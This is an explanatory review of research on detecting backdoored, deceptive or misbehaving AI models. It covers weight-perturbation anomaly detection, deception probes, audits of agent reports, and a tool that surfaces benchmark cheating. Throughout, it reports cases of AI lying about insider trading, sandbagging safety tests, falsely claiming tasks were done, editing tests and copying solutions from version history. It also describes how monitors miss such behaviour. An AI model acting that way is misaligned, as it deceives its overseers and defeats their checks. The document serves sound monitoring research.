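In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare inputs by making many small changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and observing how its performance on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should help or harm both. Two photographs of aeroplanes, for example, may both depend on a part of the network that recognises wings, so damage to that part affects both. If performance on an input does not rise and fall with performance on any of the trusted examples, the model's output probably comes from a different mechanism. The researchers use this method instead of comparing activations partly because an adversary can make harmful processing look normal in the activations.

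For a new input $x$, let $\hat{y}$ be the model's own answer, so that the method needs no correct answer. Let $\ell(x,\hat{y};w)$ be the loss with weights $w$, which is high when the altered model no longer favours that answer. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the trusted examples, with losses $\ell(z_i;w)$. The simplest version of the score is the average correlation

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat{y};w)\big],$$

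where the correlation runs over the altered versions of the weights. A low $S(x)$ means that the trusted examples do not account for the output, so $-S(x)$ serves as the anomaly score. In a variant for images, the method averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal picture of a ship need only resemble other ships.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Their geometric argument for the method is that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend on weight changes that barely affect ordinary inputs. In a network with about 12,500 weights, they found that backdoored images were more sensitive to such changes, but they had not confirmed this in large models.

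On BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors, they used a rating that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big(1+\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})\big).$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the drop in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the drop in accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best online version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven existing defences. When attackers had tampered with only 0.1% of the training images, these scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

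Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each case, which requires knowing which images contain a trigger. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a user would probably get a lower rating from either detector. The trusted images also came from the same test collections as the normal images in the evaluation, so selection bias did not make detection harder.

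In tests of one attack on CIFAR-10, comparing against just 50 trusted images was enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and adding more images helped less beyond 250. But the method also used another 2,500 clean images to guide the changes to the weights, and the experiment did not reduce that number.

Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of contamination in the same setting. When 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the average correlation, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that keeps the best-matching class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. This suggests that other kinds of accidental impurity do little harm, but a user would be least likely to recognise the harmful kind. Keenan and colleagues say that the method requires trust in the mechanisms behind the examples as well as in the outputs, and that such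 a set may be hard to obtain.

On language models, the method reached AUROCs of 0.98 or more. In one test, the model gave a fixed hostile reply whenever a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. The method therefore finds a difference that activation-based detectors miss, but the task is easier than ARC's, in which normal and abnormal reasoning lead to the same output. Here, the evaluation counted only triggered inputs that produced the hostile reply and normal inputs that did not, so searching the replies for that phrase would have given an AUROC of 1.

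A test on the original quirky addition models comes closer to that task, because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With trusted examples from Alice alone, an offline version of the method separated the two perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the names were still Alice and Bob, so the experiment doesn't show whether easy questions can account for normal answers to hard ones. Such a test would also be slow to run on a large scale, since the method took about 12 seconds per item on a model with two billion weights, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that read activations.

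## Ordinary chat as the honest class: probes for deception

Mechanistic anomaly detection works without examples of faulty reasoning. Researchers looking for one particular fault can often supply such examples, and train a probe on good and bad examples together. Much of this work concerns *strategic deception*, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. An example would be a model hiding its abilities during a safety test.

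Such a probe still depends on a reference set. Honest examples help determine what the probe responds to, and a builder who wants a particular false alarm rate sets the threshold using only the honest examples. Everyday chatbot conversations are an obvious source, since there are millions of them and few should contain strategic deception. But most also differ from deceptive examples in topic, setting and style.

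### Training on paired instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a widely copied deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The Apollo researchers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases they inserted the same reply, such as a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They then trained the probe to tell, from the model's activations on the reply, which instruction came before it.

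The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each reply. A reply cut off at "The blue whale is the..." could still end in a truth or a falsehood, so the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt the training data from 306 true statements. They note that the probe must not read the instruction itself, because the word "honest" or "deceptive" in it would make the task trivial.

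Training finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w^\top h + b$ tends to be high for activations $h$ that follow the deceptive instruction and low for the others. A new reply with $T$ tokens then gets the average score

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right).$$

As in the basic recipe, the threshold is then a high quantile of the scores of replies believed to be honest.

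Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in much richer situations. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999, which is a strong result for probes trained on simple facts.

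### Unrelated chat and honest answers

A deception probe's measured performance depends on which honest replies it has to distinguish from lies. Unrelated chat resembles most of the text a deployed monitor would process. Honest answers from the same scenarios as the lies show whether the probe responds to the lie or to the scenario.

The two can give very different results. Suppose a scenario with a temptation to cheat raises scores by three standard deviations on average, as hard questions did in the earlier example, and lying adds one more. A threshold that flags 1% of chat then catches 95% of lies but again flags 75% of the honest answers. The AUROC for lies is 0.998 against chat and 0.76 against honest answers in the same scenarios. This probe could still help a company pick out conversations for people to read, but an alarm would be weak evidence that the model had lied.

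Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made both comparisons. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression, the method described above, was the best of several at separating deceptive replies from unrelated transcripts, and performance was "relatively similar" for deceptive and honest replies. Some test sets are built to compare deceptive replies with honest ones. The Apollo researchers' role-play set has 371 scenarios, each with one question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. AI Liar has 27 scenarios in which the two answers are also identical, and only the background information makes an answer honest or deceptive. A probe cannot separate these pairs by topic, though the background may still affect its score.

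Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies, using Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. With the original pair of instructions, the AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 in a game where the prompt instructed the model to lie, 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 for questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, in which a prompt pressures the model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly. The model and most of the tests differ from Apollo's, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the choice of honest examples.

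Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore differed between the two classes in nearly every dataset, but the general probe often missed the difference. It is harder to say whether that difference was deception or a quirk of how people assembled the dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that a developer should decide which kind of deception matters and train a probe for it. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they used the test labels to choose, so this figure is an upper bound. A single pair of instructions chosen in advance reached 0.721.

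They also cite follow-up work in which instruction-pair probes often flagged fiction and role play. This may be because the probes partly detect the difference between recalling facts and inventing things. If so, a threshold set on chat with few stories would produce many false alarms for a novelist, much as the day staff's threshold did for the night shift.

Builders can try to remove such shortcuts by choosing honest examples that match the bad ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) does this for a related problem, detecting instructions that an attacker has planted in material an AI agent reads. In the standard training data, attacks differ from harmless examples in position and formatting. For each formatted attack in the training runs, the researchers added a "clean twin" that has the same material in the same position, without the attack.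 They also added harmless look-alikes with similar formatting. In applications outside the training data, the probes then flagged 6% of clean twins, down from 39%, and 10% of look-alikes, down from 81%. The change also reduced detection of attacks in plain text from 89% to 58%.

### Truth and compliance

Careful matching does not settle what a probe measures if two explanations fit every training example. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. A researcher who trusts only the honest contexts would train a "truth" probe on the ally's questions. There, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so a probe for truth and a probe for compliance have identical training data and are the same probe.

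For the rival, the two labels are opposites. Any fixed score therefore satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{compliance}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, the ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the answer the task called for. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so someone who mistook the ally-only probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

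Checking the probe on more trusted examples would not have exposed the ambiguity. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out questions from the ally, but on the rival's questions one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The evidence comes from a very simple game with one-letter or one-digit answers. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probe, and Jayabahu did not test the two with equal numbers. In a version where the model had to work out the bit, no tested model deceived reliably. Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity explains the 0.374 on MASK. However, the logical point does not depend on these results, and Mallen and colleagues had noted a similar ambiguity in probes trained on their quirky models' truthful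 answers.

Training on both contexts requires labelled deception, which nobody has for a model that has not yet been caught. Instruction pairs avoid this difficulty by labelling the instruction in place of the behaviour. How closely the two labels agree depends on how often the model lies under each instruction. If those rates are $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$, and each instruction appears equally often, the labels agree on a share

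$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

of the replies. A model that lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive gives 79%. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that did not state the bit at all, so that none of them was a lie. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received. High accuracy on instruction pairs is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lies.

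### Doubts about both labels

Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. The labels depend on what a model believes and intends, and behaviour that looks like a lie often has another explanation. One of those colleagues, Chughtai, had also worked on the Apollo probe.

Misleading output may be a reflex rather than a strategy. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second model, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get round the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. A detector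 of strategic deception should flag the summaries only in the first case, but the summaries alone do not show which case applies.

Role play is another. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would describe a character. MASK counts this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt the model believed it was in the situation, and an author who writes a lying character is not deceiving the reader. When they asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, it very often answered "AI safety researcher". They acknowledge that asking about a prompt may make the fiction more obvious.

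A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini maintained this identity under most questioning, but dropped it more readily when it was asked to "pretend" to be Qwen. If the prompt changed the model's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" is false but honest. A dataset that labels the statement a lie because Gemini identifies itself differently in other contexts would train a probe to treat an honest error as deception.

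Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether fiction should count.

Researchers could also label responses using the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If it contains a plan to mislead, the response is usually clearly deceptive. Smith and colleagues think this method is sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But any deception a model didn't write down would be labelled honest and contaminate the honest class. A detector that only recognised written plans would also appear perfect when tested against these labels.

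Another approach is to train a false belief, or a habit of lying, into a model and use that model as a test case. The researcher then has to check that the belief took hold, which raises the same questions as before and gets harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied this problem. They found that many existing models trained for such tests could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in the chain of thought and carry over to new tasks. They also tested four detectors, two of them probes, on lies that 31 open models were prompted to tell, and all four worked better on more capable models. Even so, they concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". Their test models improve on earlier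 ones, but Smith and colleagues consider beliefs confirmed in written reasoning the easiest kind to verify. Detectors may do worse on beliefs that a model keeps out of its reasoning.

The case for continuing is that a detector could work before anyone can prove that it does. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones, as simple training has often generalised elsewhere in machine learning. They also think that a detector with any signal would be useful, for example for flagging suspicious reasoning during a safety evaluation. But they argue that developers need evidence that a detector is reliable before they take a drastic step, such as halting a deployment, in response to its alarm.

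They think concrete behaviour is an easier target, such as a coding agent altering tests so that its program passes. A detector for that would be useful even if the behaviour were a reflex. Labelling is also easier than in a conversation, because an agent's actions leave a record that can contradict its words.

### Checking an agent's report against its actions

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels deception in this way. Its AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Amazon, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken file. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. An automated judge compares each report with what the agent had seen and done, without trying to establish intent. An agent that admits its failure counts as honest.

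The researchers fed the recorded runs through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The table gives the results on runs by Gemini models. "Falsification" means an explicit false claim. The combined detector also looks for concealment and evasive wording. The last three columns give the share of deceptive runs detected when the threshold flags 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns. A turn is one step of a run.

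| Target | AUROC | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The AUROC for falsification is within the range Apollo reported, but at the strictest threshold the probe misses four in five deceptive runs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor that processes thousands of turns a day has to use a strict one. A small group of harmless turns with very high scores hardly affects the AUROC but pushes the strict threshold above the scores of most deceptive runs.

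The test had only 37 falsified runs, so 18.9% is 7 runs and 56.8% is 21. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 9–34% and 41–71%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain.

The columns also use different units, with false alarms counted per turn and detections per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn would cause at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless runs if the alarms were independent. The AUROC implies a much lower figure if it compares the same 37 falsified runs with the 295 others. In that case, an average of only 2.1% of the others score above a falsified run. Since 81% of falsified runs score below the strict threshold, at most about 2.6% of the others can score above it. The false alarms would then have to be concentrated in a few runs.

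The same judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled the real runs used for both training and testing, so the test cannot reveal the judge's consistent errors. The judge relies on recorded actions, which limits how far it can go wrong. The probes also read the activations of a model that was only processing another agent's transcript. They may detect that a report conflicts with earlier events in the transcript, which is useful for an auditor but is weak evidence of whether the original agent's activations would reveal a lie.

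### Inputs longer than the training data

Probes can also fail when inputs get longer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but they share the basic design of deception probes and similarly need harmless examples. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then inserted attack requests into long prompts full of computer code. Harmless prompts made by the same process averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

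Each threshold was set to minimise a weighted sum of errors on separate validation data, not to give a single fixed false alarm rate. In that sum, flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counted ten times as much as missing an attack, while flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity counted less than half as much as missing an attack. The final test used different data, including ordinary prompts about coding, which the validation set lacked.

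| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, best short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The averaging formula explains the first row. If 100 tokens of an attack each score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average of a 1,000-token prompt by one point. In a 900,000-token prompt, they raise it by about a thousandth of a point. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but one trained on short prompts also spreads its weight over too many tokens in long ones. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more stretches of text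 that could score high by chance, as the third row shows.

Among the probes in the table trained only on short prompts, the best compromise computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. Google has since used the findings in probes that monitor Gemini for misuse.

The linear probe flagged only 0.5% of the harmless long prompts in the first row, because it flagged almost nothing of that length. Anyone who looked only at harmless data would have mistaken this for good performance. Unrelated prompts also understated the false alarm rate on cybersecurity, the subject that mattered. The same probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts, but 11.4% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity.

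### Many honest examples and few deceptive ones

If a model rarely deceives people, its developer might have thousands of honest examples and only a few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026, first presented at a 2025 workshop), Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether having many more good examples than bad ones helps when training a probe. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from MASK. They trained some probes on equal numbers of good and bad examples, and others on the same few bad examples with 1,750 harmless emails or 340 honest answers.

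With 1 to 10 bad examples, the additional good examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple calculation suggests why the benefit is limited. One way to build a probe is to take the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If individual activations vary equally in both, the variance of that difference is proportional to

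$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{bad}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{good}}}.$$

With five good and five bad examples, the sum is 0.4. Raising the number of good examples to 1,750 lowers it to about 0.2, roughly what ten of each would give. With only five bad examples, adding more good ones can't lower it below 0.2. With 100 of each, the sum is only 0.02, so halving it matters less.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the bad examples this way improved the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying their number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style, which is a source artifact.

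Extra harmless examples helped less when the test data differed from the training data. On spam text messages, probes trained with few spam emails and many harmless ones had an AUROC 0.012 higher than probes trained on balanced data, but their detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. With 50 to 150 spam emails, their AUROC was 0.011 lower and their detection rate 5.9 points lower. The extra harmless emails may have taught the probes more about email than about spam. The gain for dishonesty depends on MASK's labels, which count the secret service agent's answer to the President as a lie.

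## AI agents compared with approved runs and with one another

An agent's logs are often easier to obtain than its activations. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't attach a probe to it, but can record which tools the agent calls, what the agent sends them and what they return. One way to define normal behaviour in these logs is to learn a profile from approved runs. Another is to compare groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks, and have a person judge what sets one group apart.

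### A profile of approved runs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe a detector that learns its profile from tool calls alone. Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up keywords for the symptoms, analyses the patient's description, and then calls a tool for each department the patient should visit. The detector works in five steps:

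1. Record approved runs at the gateway between the agent and its tools. The log contains each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. Assign each tool to a level, based on the earliest position at which it appears in any approved run. The keyword lookup comes first and the analysis second. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share the third level, because some runs call one first and some the other.
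3. Split each run into short units that pass through the levels in order. A run that ends with orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
4. Summarise the units as rules with conditions, for example that a referral to orthopaedics goes with a complaint such as ankle pain.
5. Check the structure of each new run against the levels and, if it passes, check its meaning against the conditions. Flag the run if it fails either check.

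Splitting the runs keeps the profile small. Five departments can follow one another in 120 orders, and a detector that stored whole runs would need an example of each. The conditions catch errors that leave the order intact. For example, an agent may use familiar tools in a familiar order but wrongly refer a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the detector on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. They also report that it caught attacks by a technology company's own security testers, which is useful evidence from outside the benchmark. Every abnormal run in the benchmark breaks either the expected order or the consistency of meaning, the two things the detector checks, so the scores provide little evidence about how well it detects other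 kinds of fault.

The results also look better than they would in ordinary use, because nearly one run in five is abnormal. Suppose that all 1,300 normal runs were in the test and that the detector missed as many abnormal runs as it raised false alarms. An F1 of 0.93 would then mean 21 misses and 21 false alarms, for a false alarm rate of 1.6%. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 17 false alarms for every correct alarm.

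As Liu, Ruan and colleagues define this kind of profile, new approved runs can add permitted relations between tools but never remove them. If someone contaminated the profile by approving a bad run by mistake, that run's order of calls could remain acceptable however many clean runs followed.

### Tests made from altered runs

Misbehaving agents are hard to collect in large numbers, so researchers often make anomalies by altering good runs. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 37,625 expert runs on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web browsing, and used a language model to discard those with faulty reasoning. They then changed one step in each remaining run, usually not an early one. The change could be a logical error, a wrong tool or a pointless detour. In some runs they inserted a message that the task was complete and had the agent carry on. A language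 model then wrote the rest of the run to fit the change.

This produced 31,742 altered runs, each paired with its original. Liu, Zhang and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for testing and used the rest to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to recognise the altered runs. The trained model is a classifier that learned from both good and bad examples, although they describe the task as anomaly detection. Training raised its F1 from 70.4% to 81.8%. It also raised the rate at which the model identified both the faulty step and the error in it from 5.5% to 53.8%.

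The evaluation is circular because the same procedure made the anomalies for training and testing. The first part of an altered run comes from the original collection and the rest from another language model, so a detector could recognize the run by a change in style partway through. It could also rely on a completion message in the middle of a run. Reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the assigned type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases. This shows that the alterations produced the intended types of anomaly, but not that agents produce such anomalies on their own.

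In early trials, Liu, Zhang and colleagues noticed one sign of a shortcut. Models named the right step about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. They therefore adopted a stricter measure that also requires a roughly matching description of the error. This makes the reported figure more meaningful, but the accuracy of the early guesses suggests that the procedure left clues to where the change was.

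They also trained a version without any runs from simulated physical environments and tested it on those runs. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version trained on all the domains. They take this as evidence that the model learned general rules for checking a run. However, the same procedure altered the runs in every domain, so a detector that had only learned to recognise signs of that procedure would transfer just as well. Testing on runs that failed without being altered could show which explanation is right.

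Another study shows how much can depend on having an original run to branch from. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses the user's instructions as the standard of normal behaviour. Its monitor estimates at each step whether the agent has kept to its permitted role, its goal and the available evidence. In some test runs, the agent follows a harmless run up to a marked point and then drifts from the task. The monitor detected this drift with an F1 above 93% on every benchmark when it used either of the two larger language models tested to interpret the steps.

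Failures without such a reference run were harder to detect. In these failures, an agent might rely on weak evidence or keep working after finishing the task, while each step still seemed consistent with the last. Detecting them depended on whether an outside observer could see that the task was complete. The high scores on drift have a further limitation, because He and colleagues designed each type of drift to violate one of the three properties their monitor measures.

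### Runs that failed on their own

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of profile on both altered runs and real failures. They reduced each message in a log to a label, such as "search" or "edit", and listed which labels directly follow which, leaving out most pairs that occur only once. A new run's *replay fitness* is the share of its steps that come before the first pair not on the list. If a 20-step run first departs from the list at step 7, its fitness is 6/20, or 0.3. In each of the twelve collections they studied, new runs averaged a fitness of at least 0.997, so the profile covers ordinary variation well.

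The synthetic anomalies were runs with 10% of their labels replaced at random. Replay fitness separated them from unaltered runs with an AUROC of at least 0.917, but it separated runs that failed their task from runs that succeeded with an AUROC of only about 0.50.

The likely reason is that a random replacement often creates a pair of steps that agents never make, whereas a struggling agent tends to repeat ordinary steps, all of which can be on the list. In SWE-agent, a collection of 2,000 runs by a coding agent, failed runs looped back to an earlier state 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 for successful runs.

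The reference set may also be part of the problem. Cho and colleagues built it from both failed and successful runs, and about five in six of the SWE-agent runs had failed. A list made only from successful runs had 16 permitted transitions, while one made only from failures had 60, so approving only successes might have exposed some of the failures. However, there were five times as many failed runs, which would tend to produce a longer list anyway. In three sets of customer-service tasks, successes and failures gave identical lists, so excluding the failures would not have helped.

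Cho and colleagues also built a broader anomaly score that needs no labelled failures. It combines unlisted transitions with how often the agent is in each state, how much the agent loops, how the run ends and how long the run is. The table gives AUROCs for detecting failed tasks in SWE-agent and in SWE-smith, a synthetic collection of 500 coding runs.

| Score | SWE-agent | SWE-smith |
|---|---:|---:|
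| Unlisted transitions | 0.563 | 0.406 |
| Unusual time in each state | 0.707 | 0.605 |
| Unusual ending | 0.711 | 0.429 |
| Excess loops | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Combined | 0.747 | 0.653 |

These results are better than chance but much worse than those on altered runs. An unusual ending was the best single sign of failure in SWE-agent but was slightly misleading in SWE-smith. In SWE-smith, excess loops alone did better than the combined score. Without labelled failures, a user could not tell which components of the score to trust.

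The ten highest-ranked SWE-agent runs were all failures, but about 84% of all the runs had failed, so ten runs chosen at random would all be failures about 18% of the time. In SWE-smith, two of the top ten had failed, roughly what random selection would give. A classifier trained on labelled failures and given additional information, such as message lengths and error rates, reached 0.799 and 0.703.

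Failing a task is also different from misbehaving. An agent that cheats to pass the tests counts as a success in these data, and its run could end up in a set of approved runs. A profile this coarse would probably miss the cheating too. In SWE-smith, every command the agent enters in a terminal is labeled "bash", whether it runs the tests or copies the answer. One collection, ATBench, has labels for safety instead of success. A classifier trained on those labels reached 0.894, but Cho and colleagues did not report an unsupervised score for ATBench.

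### Comparing groups of actions

Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University search a model's behaviour for problems without a list or labelled examples of what to look for, a task they call *unsupervised monitoring*. Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, so nobody has to choose approved runs. It selects the actions a person should read first, and the person judges whether they are wrong.

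They illustrate the need for such a tool with an agent that was supposed to fix a software fault. The agent found the official solution by running `git log`, which lists a project's past changes. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, saw only this action and called it "a routine investigation step". When Zhong and colleagues described the trick, the same judge recognised it at once. This is only one example, but it shows that an automated judge can overlook a kind of cheating that isn't covered in its instructions.

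Hodoscope first breaks each run into *actions*, which are single tool calls with their results. A language model summarises what the agent did in each action, and its probable reason, in two lines of about ten words. The summary leaves out file and project names. For example, displaying part of a file from the web framework Django becomes "read a range of lines from a source file", with the purpose of inspecting the surrounding logic. Without this step, actions might group together because they involve the same project, even if the agents were doing different things.

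Another model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method, t-SNE, then places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. If the groups differ in size, Hodoscope temporarily copies actions from the smaller ones so that the largest does not dominate the layout.

Next, the program estimates how densely each group's actions cover the map. It places a small bell curve over every action and averages the curves within each group. Let $\hat f_g(p)$ be the density of group $g$ at point $p$, and let $K$ be the number of groups. The *density difference* is

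$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

The second term is the average density of the other groups. If the target group has a density of 0.06 at some point and the others average 0.01, the difference is 0.05. If every group has a density of 0.06 there, the difference is zero, no matter how bad the behaviour at that point is. The map shows positive differences in red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

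Hodoscope can also put the target group's actions in order for review. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference. Each later choice maximises

$$w\big(\Delta_g(x_i)\big)\cdot\min_{j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert,$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already chosen, and $w$ is a weight that rises with the density difference. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already chosen. It stops the list from filling up with near-copies of one action. Actions that are no more common in the target group than elsewhere usually keep a small weight, so a reviewer may eventually reach them too.

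Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, this approach can flag an action that is very common within its own group, as long as it is rare in the others.

### Three cases of cheating

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on about 63,700 actions from three sets of runs. They report that each discovery took less than ten minutes and required reading at most 12 actions.

The new discovery was in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. The benchmark's makers had left the project's version history in place, so an agent could look up an earlier version and copy the missing code. Hodoscope compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models and highlighted a cluster of actions that searched this history. After Zhong and colleagues reported the fault, the maintainers removed the history and scored the models again.

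Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the tool could find known faults. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the task. They compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with those on the original, solvable versions. The impossible tasks produced several distinctive clusters, in which the model edited the tests, wrote code for special cases, or kept hidden records to satisfy contradictory checks. The comparison suited the tool well because the original tasks gave the model far less reason to cheat.

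The other known fault was in an early evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model. The evaluation used outdated software images that exposed future solutions in the project history. Hodoscope compared the model's actions with those of four other models and found a cluster of `git log` commands. These commands made up just 79 of its 4,006 actions (2.0%), but they were close together on the map.

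### How much reading the ranking saves

To measure how much reading the method saves, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They used simple rules to identify clear cases, such as a change to a test file. They repeated each test ten times, each with a random half of the actions and a new map. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the average position of the first case, so lower is better.

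| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outliers from other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

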